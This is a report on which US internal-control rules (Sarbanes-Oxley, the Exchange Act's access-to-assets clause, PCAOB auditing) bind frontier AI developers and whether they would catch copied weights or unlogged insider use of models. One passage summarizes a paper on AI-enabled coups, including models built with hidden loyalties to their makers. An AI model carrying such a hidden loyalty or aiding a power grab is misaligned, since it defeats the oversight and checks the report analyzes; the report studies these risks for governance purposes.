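# Which internal-control rules bind frontier AI developers, and what difference being a private company makes

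## What is an internal-control mandate, and which frontier AI developers are still private?

Internal control is the work a company does to make sure its money, its records and the conduct of its staff are what its leaders think they are. Much of it is routine, such as requiring a second signature on a large payment, comparing the ledger with the bank statement each month, and keeping a list of who may open a given file. US law requires some companies to do this work, let outsiders examine it and publish the result. Most of those duties apply to companies whose shares the public can buy.

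Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models. For several years, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta had these duties, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, then all private, escaped most of them despite training models of the same class. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026, listed its shares in June, and Anthropic listed in November, so by early December OpenAI was the only one of the six still private. It remains unclear how much OpenAI escapes. An AI developer also differs from a bank or a carmaker in that its own staff can use a very capable model, sometimes before anyone outside knows that the model exists, and the company may keep no record of what they did with it. Whether the duties on the other five companies cover this use is also unclear.

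### Internal control and its three objectives

Internal control is usually defined as a process that a company's board, managers and other staff carry out to gain "reasonable assurance" that the company will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. This definition comes from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which five American accounting and finance associations formed in 1985 to sponsor an inquiry into fraudulent financial reporting. Most US public companies assess their financial controls against COSO's *Internal Control—Integrated Framework* (2013), which revised a 1992 version.

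In that wording, a "process" is something people keep doing, so a policy nobody follows does not count. "Reasonable assurance" is less than certainty, partly because perfect control would cost more than the losses it prevents, and partly because people make mistakes and collude. COSO also concedes that managers can override the controls they run, which is a problem for any company whose most senior people have the widest access to its most valuable systems.

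The University of Arizona's *Objectives and Components of Internal Control* explains the three objectives. Operations means how well and efficiently the organization runs, including protecting assets against loss. Reporting covers financial and non-financial information for both outsiders and the organization's own managers. Compliance means following the laws and procedures that apply to the organization.

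Suppose a developer rents $40 million of computing power in a month. One employee places the order, another confirms that the supplier delivered, and a third releases the payment. Months later, an internal auditor traces a sample of such bills from the order to the ledger. COSO divides internal control into five components. The control environment is whether the company's leaders take the rules seriously. Risk assessment is recognizing that computing bills are large enough to hide fraud. Dividing the job among several employees is a control activity, passing the delivery confirmation to the person who pays is information and communication, and the auditor's sampling is monitoring.

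The same design would work for a model. One employee asks for access to an unreleased system, a second approves it, the software records each session, and somebody outside the team reads a sample of the records. A usage log is this record of who ran which model, when and for what purpose. COSO's definition does not exclude it. A log could protect an asset (operations), help the board see how staff use the company's models (reporting) and show whether staff followed the company's rules (compliance). If the law does not require one, that is because the law covers much less of internal control than COSO describes.

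### The four parts of a mandate

COSO is a private body, and its framework is voluntary. Parts of internal control become mandatory when a statute, regulator or stock exchange requires them. Such a mandate sets whom it binds, what they must control, who checks the controls, and who learns the result.

Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after a run of accounting scandals, is the best-known American internal-control mandate. It binds companies that file annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of the securities markets. These companies must have controls that keep their financial statements reliable. Management assesses the controls first, and at larger companies the outside auditor then gives its own opinion. The results appear in the annual report, where investors can read them.

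It is useful to look at each part of a rule separately because a rule can be strong in one part and weak in another. A law can bind every developer in the country and describe the right controls, yet let each company alone judge whether it has them. A contract can give an outside examiner wide access but keep the findings from the public. Section 404 is strong on checking and publicity, but it covers only one kind of control and only some companies. A broad rule that no one checks may well change less inside a company than a narrow one that an auditor tests every year.

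### What makes a company public

In this report, a company is public, or a "reporting company," if it must file periodic reports with the SEC. Any other company is private, whatever its size.

The most familiar way to become a reporting company is to list shares on a stock exchange. Shares that trade on a national exchange must be registered under section 12(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, as the accounting firm PwC explains in its guide to the rules. A company also takes on reporting duties if it sells shares to the public under an effective registration statement. A company that does neither can still become a reporting company by accumulating shareholders. Under section 12(g), described in the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration*, this happens when a company has more than $10 million in total assets and a class of shares with at least 2,000 holders of record, or at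 least 500 who are not "accredited investors", the SEC's term for people and institutions with the wealth or expertise to look after themselves.

After that, the company must file annual and quarterly reports, as well as reports when certain major events occur. It files them through EDGAR, the SEC's electronic system, where anyone can read them immediately.

Under these tests, a firm with $11 million in assets and 2,100 shareholders of record must report, but OpenAI, worth $852 billion in June 2026, need not as long as it neither lists nor sells shares to the public and its count of holders, which excludes many employees, stays below the limits. A company's computing power, its models' capabilities, and the harm they could cause if misused play no part in the tests.

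The rules differ for private companies because Congress wrote the securities laws to protect investors. Someone who buys ten shares through a broker cannot visit the company or demand to see its books, so the law makes the company publish audited accounts and maintain the systems that produce them. A fund that puts a billion dollars into a private company can negotiate for its own access to information. This division is sensible for protecting investors but works much less well for everyone else, because a private company's backers negotiate for information that bears on their money, and a person harmed by the misuse of a model has no part in those negotiations. Some control duties apply whether or not a company is listed, including parts of criminal, sanctions and privacy law and the newer AI statutes. But the detailed requirements for annual assessment, outside attestation and independent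 audit committees apply mostly to listed companies.

### The six developers in December 2026

| Developer | Status on 5 December 2026 | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Public | Google listed on Nasdaq in August 2004; Alphabet took its place as the listed parent in October 2015 |
| Microsoft | Public | Listed on Nasdaq in March 1986 |
| Meta | Public | Listed on Nasdaq, as Facebook, in May 2012 |
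| xAI | Part of a public company | SpaceX acquired it on 2 February 2026; SpaceX shares began trading on 12 June 2026 |
| Anthropic | Public | Began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 |
| OpenAI | Private | Announced a confidential SEC filing on 8 June 2026; expects to list in the first half of 2027 |

The contrast between three public developers and three private ones has been out of date since June 2026.

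xAI needs some care, because it never listed shares of its own. Elon Musk controlled both it and SpaceX, his rocket company, and he announced on Monday 2 February that one would buy the other, as Tamsut reported in *Elon Musk-owned SpaceX acquires his xAI* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus it filed on 3 June, gives the same day as the effective date of the merger. The prospectus also restates SpaceX's past accounts to include those of xAI and of X, the social network that xAI had taken over in March 2025. So xAI reaches the public-company rules as a subsidiary. Its costs flow into SpaceX's financial statements and its bookkeeping comes under SpaceX's controls, but an auditor judging whether an error there matters will set it against the whole group, rockets and satellites included.

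SpaceX offered about 556 million shares at an expected $135 each, or $75 billion in total. Ruwitch (2026), in *SpaceX IPO makes history as largest ever*, reported that it raised roughly that sum and that the stock rose 19% on its first day. Public investors got little say in the company, since Musk would hold about 82.4% of the votes after the offering, according to the prospectus. Stock exchanges call a company "controlled" when a single holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. SpaceX told investors that it would use the exemptions from governance rules available to controlled companies, so its board may differ considerably from those of other public developers.

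Anthropic's offering was larger still, raising $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares sold at $83, opened at $111.50 and briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion. Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026) confirms the debut date and record size. At the start of December, Anthropic had been public for about two weeks. A new reporting company does not take on every control duty on its first day, so Anthropic's full set of reports on its controls will not be due for some time.

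OpenAI has only filed confidentially for an IPO, which lets SEC staff comment on a draft prospectus before the public sees it. The filing does not commit the company to going public or start its reporting duties. In a statement quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), OpenAI said it was waiting because there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", which it did not name. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, saying it was "an ill-advised moment to go public" because of "everything happening with safety", as Estrada reported in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (2026). Its president, Greg Brockman, told a conference on 4 November that the company would be ready in 2027, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026).

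The newest report, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), dated 1 December, narrows that to the first half of the year. It adds that OpenAI has cut the private funding it is seeking from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it had expected. EconoTimes is a minor outlet and names no source for the timetable, though it fits what Brockman said. The date could easily slip, because Altman's stated reason has no obvious end date and a company that can still raise billions privately is under less pressure to list.

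OpenAI voluntarily follows some public-company practices. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said in April that it was already "acting with the good hygiene of a public company", and ABC News gave the example that it measures revenue the way a listed firm would have to report it. This is useful and normal preparation for a listing, but it is not a mandate. OpenAI chooses which practices to adopt and can drop them without telling anyone. The example also concerns only revenue. When Friar described what changes on listing, she said "people are checking your balance sheet", and a balance sheet doesn't show what an executive asked a model to do.

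### Three test cases

Whether this matters for the control of AI depends on what a given rule would catch. Three hypothetical events, each possible at any of the six companies, make that easier to judge.

1. Copied weights. An engineer copies the weights of an unreleased model and takes them out of the company.
2. The unlogged insider. A senior insider with valid access uses a powerful model for a private or political end, and the company keeps no usage log.
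3. False costs. Staff record the company's spending on computing falsely.

Existing law squarely covers falsely reported costs. Suppose a training run costs $3 billion and the finance staff book it as equipment with a five-year life. The accounts then show a cost of $600 million this year instead of $3 billion, which overstates profit by $2.4 billion. WorldCom, a telephone company, did much the same with its network costs before it collapsed in 2002. Catching such misstatements is the main purpose of a rule on financial controls, so this case serves as a baseline for the other two.

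Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run it. Taking them looks like the theft of an asset, which COSO's operations objective plainly covers. But copying leaves the original in place and the company's accounts still balance, so a control that counts the company's assets won't detect the theft. Controls on who can access the files and alarms on large outbound transfers would work better.

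An insider whose use of a model is not logged is a harder case. A chief executive might spend a month of evenings having an unreleased model plan a campaign to discredit a regulator, or look for flaws in a rival's network. The executive's access is valid, no file leaves the company, and no entry in the ledger is false. The compliance objective applies only if a law or company procedure forbids the use, and even then nobody can show a breach without a record of it. The executive may also have the authority to decide whether the company keeps such records, which is a clear example of the override problem.

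*AI-Enabled Coups*, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organization Forethought in April 2025, explains why this kind of use could matter far beyond one company. People who seize power have always needed help from others, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse or reveal the plan. The paper argues that AI more capable than humans could remove much of that check. Leaders could replace staff with systems loyal only to them, or the head of an AI project could build in a hidden loyalty that surfaces later. In the third route, the closest to the unlogged insider, a few senior people get sole use of superhuman abilities in strategy, persuasion, cyberattack or weapons design, and use them to build up power until they can take the rest. The paper proposes, among other remedies, that AI projects enforce rules against misuse and that several independent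 parties have access to the strongest systems.

The argument covers what a small group could do, but gives no good way to estimate how often one would try. Even a brilliant plan would still have to get past banks, courts and armies that have not yet automated their work. But the case for keeping a usage log does not depend on a coup being likely, because smaller abuses, such as trading on what a model finds or spying on a critic, would go unseen for the same reason. A log would not stop a determined chief executive, especially one who could order staff to switch it off. However, if people outside the chief executive's control hold the log and read it, the chief executive would again need accomplices to hide misuse.

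## What does Sarbanes-Oxley make a public company control, and how well does it work?

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act after Enron, an energy trader, and WorldCom collapsed. Executives at both companies had published false accounts, which the same outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved. The Act requires top executives to certify a company's accounts and the controls that produce them, an outside auditor to test those controls at larger companies, and independent directors to hire and oversee the auditor. These duties are strict, but they all concern the accounts, and much of what an AI developer's staff do with its models doesn't affect the accounts.

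### What executives sign

Section 302 makes the chief executive and chief financial officer certify every annual and quarterly report. They state that they have reviewed the report, that as far as they know it contains no material untruth, and that the financial statements fairly present the company's condition. They also accept responsibility for internal controls, which they must have evaluated within the previous 90 days. Those controls must bring them material information from the whole company, including its consolidated subsidiaries, so the SpaceX executives who sign need a way to learn what happens at xAI. The SEC implements this requirement through "disclosure controls", the procedures that get information to management in time for the company's reports.

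The two officers must also tell the auditor and the audit committee about serious weaknesses in the controls and about any fraud, "whether or not material", by managers or by staff with a significant role in those controls. The fraud requirement is one of the few in the Act that apply regardless of the amount involved.

Section 906 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* adds a shorter certificate with criminal penalties. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, and one who does so willfully faces up to 20 years and $5 million. After 2002 a chief executive could no longer easily blame the accountants for a false report. But a chief executive who had used a model to plan a smear against a regulator could still sign both certificates honestly, as long as the accounts were right and the report left out nothing investors needed to know.

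### Management's report and the auditor's opinion

Section 404(a) requires every annual report to include a report on internal control over financial reporting (ICFR). According to OpenJurist's *15 USC 7262*, management must accept responsibility for these controls and assess whether they were effective at the end of the fiscal year. Because the assessment covers a single day, a control that failed in March can pass in December if the company has fixed it and the fix has been in place long enough to be tested.

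Section 404(b) then requires the outside auditor to give its own opinion, called an attestation. FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 7262* exempts any company that is neither an "accelerated filer" nor a "large accelerated filer". The SEC defines these categories mainly by public float, the market value of the shares that outside investors hold. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO) report *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025), a company is currently exempt if its float is below $75 million, or if its float is below $700 million and its revenue is below $100 million. "Emerging growth companies", with revenue under $1.235 billion, are exempt for up to five years after listing. Frontier developers are all far above these limits, although any newly listed company gets some relief in its first year.

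The newest listings could soon be exempt from auditor attestation. In May 2026 the SEC proposed to require it only from companies that have at least $2 billion of public float on two successive annual measuring dates and have filed reports for at least 60 consecutive months (law firm Venable, *SEC Proposes Public Company Reporting Reform*, 2026). Management at every company would still have to assess its controls each year (law firm Cooley, *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Rules and Expanded Disclosure Accommodations*, 2026). The SEC expects 26.7% of reporting companies to become newly exempt (Gibson Dunn, *SEC Proposes Amendments to Streamline and Recalibrate Filer Status Determinations*).

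The proposal would still require an attestation from 19.2% of companies, which together hold 93.5% of all public float, according to the SEC estimate in Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*. The SEC published that estimate before SpaceX and Anthropic listed. Because the 60-month test applies regardless of size, neither company would need an auditor's opinion on its controls until its report for 2031 if the SEC adopts the rule as proposed. OpenAI could go without one until 2032 if it lists next year. The companies could still pay for an attestation voluntarily, as some exempt companies do.

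In a July letter to the SEC, George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, supported simpler categories but objected to the plan. Georgiev (2026) argues that Congress meant the relief for young companies to be temporary, whereas the proposal would make lighter duties the norm for about 81% of domestic companies. He also doubts that the SEC has the power to do this. The statute supports the SEC on this point, because it defines the exempt companies by reference to the SEC's own rule. But Congress wrote the exemption in 2010, when that rule drew the line at $75 million, and is very unlikely to have had trillion-dollar companies in mind. The plan was still a proposal at the end of October.

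### The audit committee and internal audit

The SEC put Section 301 into effect through Rule 10A-3, which bars stock exchanges from listing a company without an independent audit committee. The committee's members must sit on the board, take no fees from the company apart from their pay as directors, and have no controlling stake in it or other close affiliation. They hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor, and they can engage their own lawyers at the company's expense. Controlled companies are not exempt, so although SpaceX may fill other board committees with insiders, Musk cannot sit on its audit committee.

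The committee must also set up procedures for handling complaints about "accounting, internal accounting controls, or auditing matters", and employees must be able to raise concerns about questionable accounting or auditing confidentially and anonymously. An engineer could use these procedures to report false entries for computing costs, but would have a harder time using them to report that the chief executive had used an unreleased model against a critic. A sensible committee would probably read that complaint anyway, and many companies take complaints on any subject, but the Act doesn't require them to.

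The exchanges add their own rules, which differ on internal audit, the checking of a company's controls by its own employees or contractors. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) requires every listed company to have an internal audit function that continually assesses its risk management and internal control for management and the audit committee. A company may outsource this work, but not to its outside auditor. Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic trade, has no such requirement. It proposed one in early 2013 but withdrew it that May after companies complained, largely about the cost.

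In practice the gap between the two exchanges' rules is smaller than it sounds, because a large company can hardly produce its section 404 report without staff who test controls. WorldCom was a Nasdaq company, and its internal auditors uncovered its false entries. The NYSE rule is broad. It refers to risk management and internal control in general, not only in finance, so internal auditors could review how staff use a powerful model and stay well within its terms. The rule doesn't require such reviews, however, and a Nasdaq company can limit its internal auditors' work to the accounts without breaking any exchange rule.

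### How an auditor decides what to test

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit body that the Act created to oversee auditors, sets the rules for attestation. Its governing standard, *AS 2201* (2007), prescribes a "top-down" approach, in which the auditor begins with the published accounts and works back to the systems behind them. For example, a hypothetical company of roughly Alphabet's size might earn $120 billion a year before tax, sell access to AI models through a cloud business, and train new models on its own computing clusters.

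The auditor has to decide how large an error must be to matter to investors. The standard gives no percentage, but auditors often start at about 5% of pre-tax profit, which here is $6 billion. They test to a lower figure because small errors add up. A smaller error can also be material because of its nature, for example if it was deliberate.

The auditor must also evaluate controls that affect the whole company, judging whether top managers show integrity, whether the audit committee understands its job, and whether anything stops senior managers from overriding other controls. The auditor looks closely at how the company closes its books at the end of the period, because late entries are a common way to falsify results.

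From there the auditor picks out the significant accounts and the claims each one implies. A figure for servers implies that they exist, that the company owns them and that it has valued them properly, while a figure for cloud revenue implies that the sales happened and that none are missing. For each claim, the auditor asks what could go wrong, and usually follows a single transaction from start to finish. For example, a customer sends a request to a model, a meter counts the computing used, a billing program applies the price, and the total reaches the ledger. If the meter counted each request twice, revenue would be overstated by billions.

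The auditor therefore tests the control that would catch this, perhaps a daily comparison of meter readings with invoices. Under the standard, asking staff whether they do the comparison isn't enough, so the auditor watches them, inspects the records or repeats the comparison. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 12*, an older text that survives in the current rules, also requires the auditor to understand "IT general controls", such as those over who can enter a system and who can change its code.

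A defect in a company's internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is a material weakness if there is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement would not be prevented or detected. If the auditor finds even one material weakness, it must declare the company's ICFR ineffective, even when the accounts contain no error.

AS 2201 does not require auditors to test a control if its failure could not plausibly lead to a material misstatement, and it lets them skip entire business units for the same reason. *Cybersecurity and External Audit* (2019), a guide from the Center for Audit Quality, the US audit profession's trade group, says that auditors normally look only at the company systems closest to the financial data. It adds that cyber incidents usually begin in outer parts of the network, some distance from the systems auditors test.

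For the hypothetical company, the result would look something like this.

| System or record | What it feeds | Would the auditor test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Meter that counts customers' use of models | Cloud revenue | Yes |
| Orders and delivery records for chips | Value of equipment | Yes |
| Register of servers and their expected lives | Yearly depreciation | Yes |
| Machine hours by team on a shared cluster | Split between research and the cost of serving customers | Yes, if the company divides costs this way |
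| List of staff who can copy model weights | Usually nothing | Usually no |
| What staff ask an unreleased model, and its answers | Nothing | No |

The auditor may examine a log of customers' use in great detail because customers pay by use, but ignore staff use of a stronger model because nobody bills staff for it.

The shared cluster is the exception. Suppose the company spends $30 billion a year on clusters that serve both customers and researchers, and uses records of machine hours to assign 40% of that, or $12 billion, to the cost of serving customers. An error in that split could matter, so the auditor would want to know that the records are complete and that nobody can alter them undetected. A developer could build a good usage log on top of such records, but the auditor needs only the hours and the project code. A log limited to those would show that a research job ran overnight,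 but not that the job was drawing up a plan to discredit a regulator.

### The three test cases under the Act

Sarbanes-Oxley is meant to address false cost figures, but a company's size affects how well it works. In the example, finance staff book a $3 billion training run as equipment, which overstates profit by $2.4 billion. That could turn a loss into a profit at a smaller developer. At the hypothetical giant, it is 2% of pre-tax profit, well under the $6 billion starting point for materiality. The auditor would still test the controls on what staff may record as equipment, because the equipment account is so large overall. And if senior managers ordered the false entry, their fraud would be a sign of material weakness under AS 2201, whatever the amount.

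Sarbanes-Oxley comes close to covering the theft of model weights by copying. The definition of ICFR in AS 2201 includes the prevention or timely detection of "unauthorized acquisition, use, or disposition" of assets, but only where this could have a material effect on the financial statements. US accounting rules make companies expense most research spending immediately, so weights that cost billions of dollars to produce may appear on the balance sheet at little or nothing. In that case, copying them would not make the reported figures wrong. A company that discovered the theft might have to account for lawsuits or lost business, and under the Center for Audit Quality's guide, auditors consider how a material breach affects the accounts, but both steps come after the weights have been stolen. The Exchange Act's separate wording on "access to assets" may cover more.

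These controls would almost entirely miss an insider whose use of the model isn't logged. If the chief executive's evenings with the model used $50,000 of computing, that is less than a thousandth of 1% of $6 billion. The definition covers "use" of an asset, but this sum is far too small to be material. A better argument is that an auditor who learned of the scheme would have good reason to question top management's integrity and to rely less on its word. If the scheme amounted to fraud against the company, the small sum would not excuse it either. But someone would have to find the scheme first, and AS 2201 does not require auditors to search for weaknesses smaller than a material one. The controls it suggests against management override concern things like journal entries, estimates and related-party transactions.

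### The argument over cost

Critics of the Act mostly attack the auditor's attestation. PYMNTS's *House Committee Hearing Assesses Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Impact on Capital Markets* reports that at a House hearing in June 2025, Ann Wagner, the Republican chair of the capital markets subcommittee, complained about companies making decisions to avoid "a duplicative audit". It also reports that David Scott, a Democrat on the subcommittee, wrote on X that undermining the Act would reduce investor confidence. Reason's opinion piece *Sarbanes-Oxley Promised To Protect Investors. It Ended Up Freezing Them Out* (2025) blames the Act for much of the growth of private equity and argues that ordinary investors lost the chance to own companies that would otherwise have gone public.

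Auditors do not bill separately for attestation, so the GAO estimated its cost by comparing companies' total audit fees before and after they lost their exemption between 2020 and 2022. Among 98 such companies, the median fee rose by $219,000, or 13%, in the year of the change. It had risen by $80,000 the year before, probably because some companies paid for early tests, and it rose by $47,000 the year after. In a statistical model that controlled for revenue, fees were 19% higher for companies without the exemption. The sample was small and the GAO warns against generalizing from it, but the results are consistent with earlier work.

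Companies also spend money on compliance internally. Those with more than $10 billion in revenue spent an average of about $1.8 million a year, less than 0.02% of revenue, according to a 2023 survey by the consulting firm Protiviti that the GAO cites. Some companies pay much more than is typical. One director told the GAO that the hours auditors spent testing controls at a single company grew from 3,000 in 2012 to 8,000 in 2024, raising the fee from about $900,000 to $3 million.

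These sums can hurt a small biotechnology company with no sales, but they are trivial for a business that raises $75 billion in one offering, and they can hardly explain why SpaceX stayed private for 24 years. A better argument that the Act deters large developers from listing is that its main costs are indirect. Allen and Lewis-Western (2025), two accounting researchers who gave written testimony for the June hearing, said that financial regulation has important indirect costs that may arise whatever a company's size. Managers' time is a likely example. Still, nobody has proven that the Act keeps companies from going public. The GAO found research linking a 2012 package of relief for young companies to more listings, but the package changed so many rules at once that nobody could isolate the effect of dropping the attestation.

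### Whether the reports give warning

The Act's supporters say that testing makes companies fix their controls and warns investors when they haven't. Restatements, which correct accounts a company has already published, are one way to check this claim, because a serious error usually means that a control failed.

Internal-control reports often fail to warn of errors in a company's accounts. In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012), Sarah Rice and David Weber studied companies that had restated their accounts because of errors linked to weak controls. Only about a third had reported the weakness while the accounts were wrong, and the share fell over time. Larger companies and clients of the big audit firms were less likely to report weaknesses, which is not encouraging for frontier developers. A later study by Camélia Radu and Aline Segalin Zanella (2023), which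 the GAO summarizes, similarly found that auditors had given adverse opinions on controls at 34% of the companies that later restated their accounts, and clean opinions at the other 66%.

Companies and auditors evidently find it far easier to see a weak control once it has let an error through. In the GAO's sample of 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023, management admitted to ineffective controls in 93.

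None of this measures prevention, because a company whose controls stopped an error never enters a sample of restatements. Comparing companies with and without an auditor's attestation gives a better idea of it. SEC figures for 2014 to 2016, reproduced by the GAO, show that an average of 4.0% of emerging growth companies and 1.5% of the largest filers made material restatements each year. Emerging growth companies are exempt from attestation, but they are also younger, so the gap may not be due to the exemption. Small exempt companies restated at 2.5% a year and mid-sized companies that needed an attestation at 2.7%, which is no real difference.

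*Benefits and Costs of Sarbanes-Oxley 404(b) Exemption* (2017), by Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay, makes the best case for attestation. They studied exempt companies from 2007 to 2014 and looked for those that had probably reported weak controls as effective. They estimated that the exemption saved these companies $388 million in audit fees but cost them $719 million in later earnings, because unreported weaknesses were not fixed. The estimate depends on guessing which companies had hidden a weakness, so the exact figures deserve some caution. The mechanism is still believable, and it applies to any rule that lets a company assess its own controls. If a yearly audit backed by prison terms catches about a third of failing controls in time, a developer's unaudited statement that it supervises its own staff's use of AI should carry little weight.

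### The board that inspects the auditors

An attestation's reliability depends on the auditor, and PCAOB inspections are the main check on auditors. Every year, inspectors review some of each large firm's audits and list those in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Across all firms, 46% of the audits reviewed in 2023 and 39% of those reviewed in 2024 had this defect, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). Inspectors favor audits they consider risky, so the share among all audits is probably lower.

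The Big Four firms, which audit most large companies, do better. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports that their combined rate fell from 26% in 2023 to 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young, the longtime auditor of Alphabet and Meta, and Deloitte, which audits Microsoft, were both at 5%. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, were at 34% and 33%.

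Audits may not have improved that much. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds of such a fall happening by chance at 1 in 14,000. Better audits could explain it, but so could gentler inspections, and the blog finds it strange that the PCAOB has described no change in audit practice that others could copy. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* points out that the board that published the results in August was mostly new. However, preliminary figures had already shown an improvement in 2025, before the current chair took over. The Big Four's rate had also risen from 12% in 2020 to 26% in 2022. Audit quality probably doesn't change that fast, so the rate may reflect the inspectors' strictness as much as the auditors' work. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit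 profession, cautions in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) that the findings are not a complete measure of a firm's quality.

Congress gave the SEC power to approve the PCAOB's rules and budget, and required listed companies to fund the board in proportion to their market value. In the past two years, the board survived a serious attempt to abolish it, then lost 9% of its budget and about 5% of its staff, according to Canadian Accountant.

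In June, the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, set out plans to overhaul its inspection program (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*). The same month, the board proposed dropping several quality-control requirements from 2024, including one that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The SEC approved an amended version of the quality-control standard on 2 November, and it takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). In August, the PCAOB was also preparing to close the office that represented investors, according to *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (Cohn, 2026).

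The PCAOB has approved a strategy that runs to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027 (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). It will keep inspecting auditors, but because it is cutting back its demands on audit firms, it is unlikely to ask them to examine a new class of systems, especially systems that don't affect the accounts.

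## Could the duty to control access to assets cover model weights?

Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act, which is older than Sarbanes-Oxley, comes closer to covering the theft of model weights. It requires public companies to have "internal accounting controls", including controls over access to the company's assets. Unlike the auditor's test under section 404, it does not depend on whether a failure could materially misstate the accounts. In June 2024 the SEC used it against a company that had failed to keep hackers out of its computers. A month later, a federal judge rejected much the same argument in a case the SEC has since dropped. Another court would probably now hold that the provision does not cover weights, but no appeals court has decided the question.

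### The four clauses

Congress enacted the provision in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977, after hundreds of American companies admitted to bribes and other questionable payments, many hidden by false records. It binds only reporting companies, so it has applied to Anthropic since its listing but does not apply to OpenAI.

The table applies each clause to cash, which the provision plainly covers, and to model weights, on the assumption that they count as assets.

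| Clause | What the controls must reasonably assure | Cash | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| (i) | Transactions happen only as management has authorized | A clerk cannot wire $5 million without approval | Nobody can license a copy to another company without approval |
| (ii) | Records are good enough to prepare financial statements and keep track of assets | The payment appears in the ledger | The license fee appears in the ledger, though the weights may not |
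| (iii) | People have access to assets only as management has authorized | Only certain staff can release money | Only certain staff can open or copy the files |
| (iv) | The company regularly compares its records with the assets it has, and acts on differences | Staff check the ledger against the bank statement | Staff find nothing missing, because a thief who copies a file leaves the original |

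The controls need only give "reasonable assurances", which the statute defines as the degree of assurance that "would satisfy prudent officials in the conduct of their own ...", as Downes, Evangelakos and colleagues point out in *SEC Issues Report of Investigation on Cyber-Related Frauds Perpetrated Against Public Companies*. A company can therefore lose an asset without having broken the law. But prudent officials would presumably guard model weights worth billions more closely than less valuable assets.

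### From stolen cash to computer systems

In October 2018 the SEC published a report on nine public companies that had fallen for email fraud. Some of the fraudsters posed as executives and told finance staff to wire money abroad for a secret deal. Others broke into suppliers' email accounts and sent invoices with new bank details. Together the companies lost nearly $100 million and recovered almost none of it, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *After investigation, SEC issues cyberfraud alert* (2018). The SEC considered whether the companies had violated clauses (i) and (iii) but took no action against them. It warned all public companies to allow for such threats when they design their accounting controls.

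Hackers were involved, but the lost asset was cash, and ordinary payment controls could have protected it. At one company, an employee misread the table of approval limits and thought he had the chief financial officer's authority.

R.R. Donnelley & Sons, a business communications company in Chicago, lost data instead. On 29 November 2021 its detection systems began issuing alerts about malware on its network. An outside security contractor, which reviewed alerts first, passed on three and noted that criminals often used this malware for ransomware attacks. It did not pass on at least 20 others. Donnelley's staff read the three but left the infected machines connected. The hackers encrypted some computers and took 70 gigabytes of data, some of it belonging to 29 of the company's 22,000 clients. Donnelley began to respond only on 23 December, after another company with access to its network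 noticed strange traffic.

The SEC's settled order *In the Matter of R.R. Donnelley & Sons Co* (2024) treated the company's "information technology systems and networks" as assets under clause (iii). The SEC found that Donnelley had no clear system for ranking alerts, gave the staff who handled them too many other duties, and did not check the contractor's work. As a result, it lacked reasonable assurance that only authorized people could get into its systems. Donnelley's own investigation found no evidence that the hackers reached its financial systems.

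Donnelley paid $2.125 million without admitting or denying the findings, so no court ruled on them. It had left the stock exchange in February 2022, but the SEC could still charge it for failures from when it was a public company. The provision would not have covered the same failures had they happened after its reporting duties ended.

The order is the closest the SEC has come to a rule that would protect model weights. If a network that stores clients' files is an asset, then weights that cost billions of dollars to produce presumably are too.

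Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented. They had already complained that the SEC was using the provision as a "Swiss Army Statute", a tool for whatever policy it wanted companies to adopt. In *Hey, look, there's a hoof cleaner!*, Peirce and Uyeda (2024) traced the clauses to a 1973 auditing standard, and a 1977 Senate report confirms that Congress took them from there.

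The 1973 standard separates administrative controls, which govern how management decides what to authorize, from accounting controls, which protect assets and financial records. It limits safeguarding assets to preventing losses from errors, deliberate or not, in processing transactions and handling the assets involved. Peirce and Uyeda concluded that clause (iii) covers only assets that are the subject of a company's transactions. The 2018 frauds fit this reading because the fraudsters gained access to cash. Donnelley's computers do not fit it because the company was not exchanging them, even if they processed transactions.

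### The SolarWinds ruling

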